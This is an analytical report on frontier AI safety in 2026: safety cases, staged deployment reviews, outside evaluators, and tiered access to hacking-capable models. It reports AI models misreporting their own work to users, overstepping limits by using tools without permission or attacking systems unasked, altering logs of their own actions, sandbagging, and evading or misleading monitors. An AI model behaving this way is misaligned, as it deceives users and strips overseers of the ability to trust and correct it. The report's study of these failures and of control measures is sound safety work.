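In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

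A test of the model's capabilities would not have revealed either fault. OpenAI also said it hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. It therefore rejected one trained version without deciding that a model this capable was too dangerous to have.

It is less clear that OpenAI was trying to prevent a catastrophe. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product even if it never hurts anyone. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows that OpenAI objected to a model that behaved worse than the last one, but not how much deception it would accept in a model that behaved slightly better.

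The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

### Safety cases for training

If a model can do harm during training, a developer needs a way to decide whether the training is safe enough to continue. For this, OpenAI has adopted the safety case, which Google already requires before it releases a model at a critical level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

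On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make safety arguments harder for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The proposed argument covers three areas: how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. For a model learning to write software, the argument might go like this:

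1. Training is unlikely to teach the model to attack other systems, because reviewers have removed broken tasks and the graders penalise cheating.
2. If the model does learn to attack, it can't get out, because teams have repeatedly tested the barriers and repaired the weaknesses.
3. If it does get out, staff will find out and stop it before it causes serious harm.

Each step makes up for a possible failure in the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. But a model that has learned to attack other systems may also attack the barriers and the monitors. In the worst case, where the failure of the first step always makes the other two fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten. In July, METR found a small example of interference with monitoring. Agents had researched ways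 to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small alterations.

OpenAI's guidelines deal with part of this problem by requiring records that nobody can alter. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders could see it, training might teach the model to hide its intentions, making the monitors useless.

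The guidelines also try to make it hard for a training team to approve its own work. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

- Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
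- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must have a plan to pause every affected run at once.

After a serious incident, OpenAI would also have to publish its findings and tell the outsiders affected as soon as possible. This procedure is much stricter than the one that let the June run continue. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a company that has fallen behind a rival may be more willing to accept a doubtful argument.

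### A review at each of three stages

The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not deployment. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November also cover the moves to internal and external deployment.

In research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour. It trains frontier models with no live internet access, watches them closely, and has its strongest models try to break out of the same barriers. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order and doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch.

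Once employees use the model for real work, they may give it access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI can then no longer rely on a sealed environment, so it depends more on the model's behaviour, on monitoring, and on limits built into the software around the model. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before wider internal deployment. External deployment adds users whom the company doesn't know and whose purposes it can't check.

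The order makes sense because evidence about a model's behaviour accumulates as people use it, and each stage gives the model more opportunities to do harm. At every stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. Its internal safety group may look at the reviewers' decision but isn't always required to.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can test a public model and publish the results, but they can't do that with an unreleased model or a training run. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

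On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi describes their terms in detail:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | A team of six for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides haven't settled the scope of a second study |
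| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

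Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that staff who aren't on an approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's evaluators unless Apollo brings OpenAI in first. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

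OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It has reasonable grounds for keeping some secrets, since broad access to its systems would also help a spy. But none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and some of the worst mistakes in July were staff decisions. An evaluator who could study only the model would have learned a lot about the agents but little about why nobody stopped them in June.

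Outsiders may get some of that information in court instead. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Keeping a dangerous model internal

A developer that doesn't trust a model may decide not to release it. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, some of these models were far more capable than anything the public could use, and some had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some researchers thought that companies might have to restrict access to such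 models, and others asked whether training should pause until safety methods improved.

There is a good case for keeping a model internal. The company knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with the model, and can switch it off without cutting off millions of customers. It also doesn't have to worry about strangers tricking the model into helping them. Internal use can reveal things that tests don't, as OpenAI found when its long-running model misbehaved in front of a small group of staff. The company can then fix any serious faults it finds before they reach the public.

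Anthropic replied to the Axios report that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model that drove it was never meant for release and a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the attack. The models in the test also had fewer protections than the ones OpenAI sells, so being internal made them more dangerous in that respect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the case to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

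Transformer lists other ways an unreleased model can do harm. An employee with access to a version that has no refusals could use it for a cyberattack, or get a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. Outsiders might break in and use the model. A model that helps build its successors could also subtly corrupt the work, for example by hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end. Such sabotage could make later models that reach the public less safe. There is little direct evidence that models do this deliberately, but companies already rely on them to write much of their code, so it would be unwise to wait for a clear case.

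Whether internal use is safer therefore depends on what the company does with the model. A few researchers studying it in a sealed environment take much less risk than thousands of employees who let it edit code and read company messages. Wide internal use also gives the company most of the model's commercial benefit, while outsiders have almost no way to check what the model is doing. A developer that withholds a model from the public because of how it behaves should not use it on its own systems without evidence of safety as good as it would require for public release.

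The signs of hidden reasoning are the most worrying part of the Axios report, though they come from unnamed sources. Monitoring makes internal use safer than release, and a model that can mislead its monitors removes much of that advantage. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its proposal for shared limits on AI would make the ability to monitor models the main condition for passing the first limit. If a company can no longer tell what its model is trying to do, the safer course is to stop training it until the company can, because keeping the model internal isn't a cautious choice.

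## How Anthropic and OpenAI released models with strong hacking abilities in 2026

A company can give a model to some people without releasing it to everyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried several ways of doing this with models that were good at hacking. Their decisions looked very different in April, but by November they had similar systems of access.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

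On 7 April Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the previous few weeks, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

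People had already searched much of this software thoroughly. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human guidance, which suggests that an attacker could have used it without knowing where to look.

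Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called this Project Glasswing. The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

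Anthropic expected other developers to soon have models with the same abilities, and expected that some of them might be less careful, so it wanted the most widely used software repaired first. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but it didn't yet have safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which would pose less risk if they failed.

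Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, so the company used its own discretion when it decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Outsiders could not tell how much weaker the model would have had to be for Anthropic to sell it publicly.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber and Trusted Access for Cyber

A week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). This version of GPT-5.4 was fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyse compiled programs for malware and flaws without their source code, a common task for security researchers. OpenAI reported no discoveries by this model comparable to those of Mythos Preview, but it credited a separate tool, Codex Security, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws.

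OpenAI offered the model through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February and later brought under the name Daybreak. Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

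Most of those people would not get GPT-5.4-Cyber, however, because it was for the highest tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Basic approval only made OpenAI's existing models less likely to refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI also warned that it might limit use of the new model where it couldn't see what users were doing, for instance if they reached it through another company's platform.

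OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 as High for hacking, but judged that existing safeguards reduced the risk enough to deploy its ordinary models broadly. It expected versions of the same safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models it was about to release, but thought that models it had deliberately made more permissive would need tighter control over who used them.

OpenAI argued that "risk isn't defined by the model alone", because it also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. OpenAI thought it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wanted to replace manual choices with objective criteria and automated checks. It didn't mention Glasswing, but Anthropic's list of chosen partners was an obvious example of what OpenAI wanted to avoid.

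These two decisions are a poor test of the companies' attitudes to risk because the models weren't equally capable. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 by double digits on several general tests of coding and mathematics. Those tests don't measure hacking, and GPT-5.4-Cyber had extra training for security work. But Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to its skill at coding and reasoning, so Mythos Preview was probably better at hacking too. OpenAI might have restricted a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic might have sold one like GPT-5.4 to anyone. OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of what it would do with a stronger model.

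### Fable and Mythos

From June, Anthropic sold one model under two names, with different safeguards. Fable was for general customers, and Mythos, which had fewer restrictions on security work, was for approved organisations. This let Anthropic sell the model widely without giving every customer its full hacking ability.

When someone asks the general version to turn a known flaw into a working attack, Anthropic can't easily tell a bank's security engineer from a criminal. If the bank has passed Anthropic's checks, its engineer can use the less restricted version and get help.

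Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so an assessment of that model's abilities applies equally to both. If the model is too dangerous for the public, Fable is safe only as long as its safeguards work, and someone who gets past all of them has something close to Mythos. But Anthropic can loosen or tighten the safeguards without training another model, which is useful when it finds that a filter blocks too much legitimate work.

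Anthropic has since made it easier to apply for fewer restrictions. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which it had promised in April for security professionals if the new safeguards would hinder their legitimate work. The program now has three tiers of access, and applicants choose the one that fits their work. Every tier covers Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and reduces the filters that block cyber requests. The original Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

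OpenAI solved the same problem by training separate models. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its next security model. In June, OpenAI made that model more permissive and more capable, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported, while Anthropic was still dealing with US government restrictions.

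OpenAI first released its next general model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners, which it said the government had requested. It made the model more widely available in July. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking, as it had GPT-5.4, and again judged its safeguards sufficient.

The safeguards on the general model blocked most advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In response, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. It completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model with its safeguards on, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense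 Window Narrows* (2026) that it wanted trusted defenders to have such tools before attackers used AI at scale.

Separate models give some protection against theft, because someone who steals the general model doesn't get the security model's extra training. But OpenAI has to test and guard each model, and a thief would most want the ones with the fewest refusals.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

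On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, roughly, break into many well-defended systems without a person's help. OpenAI disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, but it paused the Astra work that failed to meet its new security requirements without waiting for a firm conclusion.

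By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* describes how Astra attacked a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to go from an ordinary account to complete control of the system. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws in an internal test meant to cover known ones. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

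The published evidence is slightly weaker than the threshold seems to require. It covers one browser and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. Experts also led the assessments. OpenAI may have had other results that it didn't describe. If not, it rated the model higher than a strict reading of its threshold required, which is a safer mistake than rating it too low.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI wouldn't say when it would release the broadly available version. OpenAI released it two days later. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use the model for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but not for creating exploits. For advanced security work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand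 access through Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two special tiers.

### What protected the public version

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm, and the safeguards had to cover both. A malicious user might get the model to attack someone, or the model might attack someone without being asked.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that used tricks to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backed up the refusals with filters and later reviews of suspicious activity. For accounts that looked risky, it made the model refuse a wider range of requests and included more of the user's earlier activity in its monitoring.

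OpenAI guarded against unauthorised actions by the model itself with a version of its internal monitoring, which checks the model whenever it uses tools and stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and let the model continue. If a customer's own software is using the model through the API, the task stops. OpenAI admitted that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

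OpenAI also had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

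On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed unrequested attacks in the institute's simulation far more often than Sol did. The two tests presented different temptations, and Astra's good behaviour on the one that OpenAI designed after a famous failure apparently didn't carry over to the other.

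Monitoring has to make up for such failures, and it had become harder. According to OpenAI, Astra was better than Sol, the model it replaced, at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI says that it had mostly instructed Astra to behave this way, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol in its other tests. That is a fair reply about Astra's usual behavior, but the monitors are there to catch the exceptions, and Astra would be harder to catch than Sol.

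### Whether the release followed OpenAI's framework

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The wording implies that no such standard existed at the time. OpenAI's posts show what it specified in the following year, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI specified or did |
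|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption and stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent. Paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Described rules for isolating untrusted code and for networks in which a single break-in can't open a path to the internet, and a 30-minute limit for resolving the most serious alerts. Many Astra workloads remained paused |
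| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Read literally, the rule never required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI reached its formal conclusion about Astra between 7 August and 1 September, and it had published two sets of controls by the end of that period, so development could continue as soon as the rating took effect.

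That reading is too generous if the rule is meant to stop work on a dangerous model while nobody knows how to protect it. OpenAI already had serious doubts on 7 August, and the framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that the company expects to become Critical. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads but allowed training and testing that met the new requirements. Together with the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack, this was a partial halt in which OpenAI chose what to stop.

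It's also debatable whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard at all. OpenAI listed its safeguards, which could count as specifying them, but a standard would normally also state how well they have to work, such as how many expert attempts a filter must survive or what share of dangerous actions the monitors must catch. The time limit for alerts and the rule about a single break-in come close to this. But OpenAI published no document setting out what a Critical model needs, so outsiders can check the release only against the company's conclusion that the safeguards were good enough.

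The framework was the natural place for such a standard. In 2025 OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. It was still planning that revision on 18 August 2026, and it mentioned no completed revision when it announced Astra's rating or release. OpenAI had not promised the update, but it failed to meet its own expectation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company had dissolved its preparedness team in July, which it described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

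Under the framework, OpenAI must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. OpenAI made that judgement, so the release met this requirement.

The 2023 trial version was more specific. It allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Astra might have passed under those rules as well, since they also took safeguards into account. But OpenAI would have had to commit to a score, which critics could have disputed.

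The release was therefore consistent with the 2025 framework, mainly because the framework left so much for OpenAI to decide. The company slowed down and strengthened its protections before releasing the model to the public, but nothing in the framework guarantees that it would do as much next time.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI announced a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Only select customers in Daybreak Red, the higher special tier, could use it at first, with wider access to follow, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

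The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. It also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. Criminal gangs could afford that, which is a good reason to restrict who can buy the model.

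Another reason to limit access at first was that an attacker with the same model could have rediscovered any flaws that had not yet been fixed. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners of the affected software had patched everything OpenAI found, but ETV Bharat says some of the Linux fixes were still in progress.

Customers who moved up from one special tier to the other got fewer refusals and a more capable model. On a test of attacking systems remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. The Vanguard USA also quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse.

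Customers at this level have permission to attack their own systems, so the model has to recognise where those systems end. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. At those rates, 10,000 tests would produce 7 violations instead of 551, though even 7 unauthorised attacks on real companies would be a serious problem.

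Besides relying on the model's behaviour, OpenAI added identity and account checks, required the model to check in with OpenAI more often when a request involved high-risk work, and increased its monitoring. It also had Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, try the model in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use with protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong. OpenAI refined the safeguards after this test.

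According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed. In April, OpenAI had objected to anyone deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, but by November it was choosing the first customers for its strongest hacking model, much as Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners.

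### Where the two companies converged

Both companies now sell a capable general model with protections against dangerous security work, and both loosen the restrictions for customers who pass their checks. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by replacing its list of partners with tiers that security professionals can apply for. As OpenAI's models became more capable, it began giving the strongest hacking abilities to a small group first, as Anthropic had done. This suggests that much of the difference between the companies in April came from their models rather than their principles.

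OpenAI loosely ties its release decisions to a published threshold for hacking ability, while Anthropic has no such threshold. OpenAI also trains separate models for its most trusted customers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

| Decision in 2026 | Who got access | Where it places the danger | Comparison with the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | In the model's abilities while filters are inadequate, and in who uses them | Much stricter than OpenAI, but with a stronger model |
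| April: OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted users in the top tiers of a programme planned for thousands | In the user and the level of access | Takes applications, while Anthropic picks partners |
| From June: Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos | General customers for Fable, approved organisations for Mythos | In the safeguards and the user, since the model is the same | Resembles OpenAI's split between general and permissive models |
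| September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | The public, with advanced security work for a few testers first | In the model's abilities, its users and its own behaviour | Holds back the strongest hacking functions, as Anthropic did in April |
| October: Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | In the user and the kind of work | Adopts applications and tiers, as OpenAI had |
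| November: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber | Select Daybreak Red customers | In the user, and in whether the model stays within its limits | Starts with a few chosen customers, as Glasswing did |

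## Do test results show how much harm a model could do?

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest hacking models largely because of what those models did in tests. If such tests predict harm, a capability threshold is a sound way to decide which models to restrict. If they don't, the threshold will block harmless models or let dangerous ones through, and developers would do better to concentrate on deployment, users or the model's behaviour.

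A threshold can be useful even if the tests used to apply it are somewhat inaccurate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) treats the biological threshold that the Forum's members share mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, and recommends combining several kinds of evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed it. A test that always exaggerated the danger would still be useful for this, though it would lead to unnecessary investigations and safeguards. But tests can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, and it is often unclear which error is larger.

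### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models now beat experts on many written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

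The tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in research. Of the 77 people who could use AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

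Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to the AI models made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI models may have somewhat lowered novices' chances of success, had no effect, or more than doubled them.

### What the trial rules out

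The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most untrained people into competent virologists in two months. Its finding of no significant difference is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

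Whether an uplift of 1.4 matters also depends on how many people try to make a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred novices try each year, that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without the model, and that the trial's uplift applies to the whole project. An uplift of 1.4, the central estimate, would add 0.04 expected weapons a year, and an uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval, would add 0.16. A developer whose limit was 0.1 added weapons a year would approve the model based on the first figure and reject it based on the second.

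The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and DNA fragments, and participants did the steps as separate tasks rather than carrying one product through to the end. But a real attacker might have a year instead of eight weeks, and could study in the evenings, which the trial forbade.

The models were the best available when the trial began in June 2025, but developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and a company shouldn't use it to justify deploying a model released in 2026.

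Earlier studies are even less conclusive. Hong and colleagues describe previous hands-on studies, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, as rare and either very short or limited to ten people or fewer. If about 6% of novices succeed, a ten-person trial is more likely than not to have no successes. In most other public studies, participants had to find information or write a plan, without entering a laboratory. Unlike the Boston trial, which measured what beginners could do with a model, OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss measured what skilled engineers could get a model to do on written problems.

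### Why good answers didn't help more

A common explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit skill, which people learn by practising or watching someone else. The trial's evidence for this is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to see the work done. But experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it needs tacit skill, and more than half of the people without models managed it.

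Choosing DNA fragments and reagents for the assembly task relied more on book knowledge, but the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

This makes the result less likely to hold for later models. A better model won't improve anyone's manual skill, but it may stop recommending the wrong DNA. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer such errors. If these errors caused much of the failure, repeating the trial with current models could show a considerably larger uplift.

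### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking tests are more realistic, because a model can carry out the attack itself. The UK's AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

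| Model | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Second model to complete the attack |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also completed a second, industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts |

The figures for the first version of Mythos Preview and for Opus come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the others from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, and a model with the same skill could easily succeed three times in one set and six in another. The best open-weight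 model that AISI had tested by the summer, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A model's failure on a test can also mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish the industrial network because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test didn't show how it would handle industrial equipment.

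The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no security team or defensive software, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### What defenders change

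In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking AI agent on simulated networks, first alone and then against a second agent that repaired weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded to them. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when alone and none when it faced the defender. In a business scenario, it still got through against the defender, but it progressed at a third of the speed and captured 45% fewer machines.

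The same attacker can therefore succeed or fail completely depending on who is defending, so a score from an undefended network may greatly exaggerate the harm a model could do to a well-defended one. But the defence has to be competent. When a smaller model defended the business network, it locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for companies that sell security AI or simulated networks.

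Avoiding detection seems to be a weakness of current models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that attacking agents left warning signs and triggered honeypots, which are decoys that alert the defender when somebody touches them. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most kinds of attack, but scored about the same for evasion (52%, compared with 51% for Sol).

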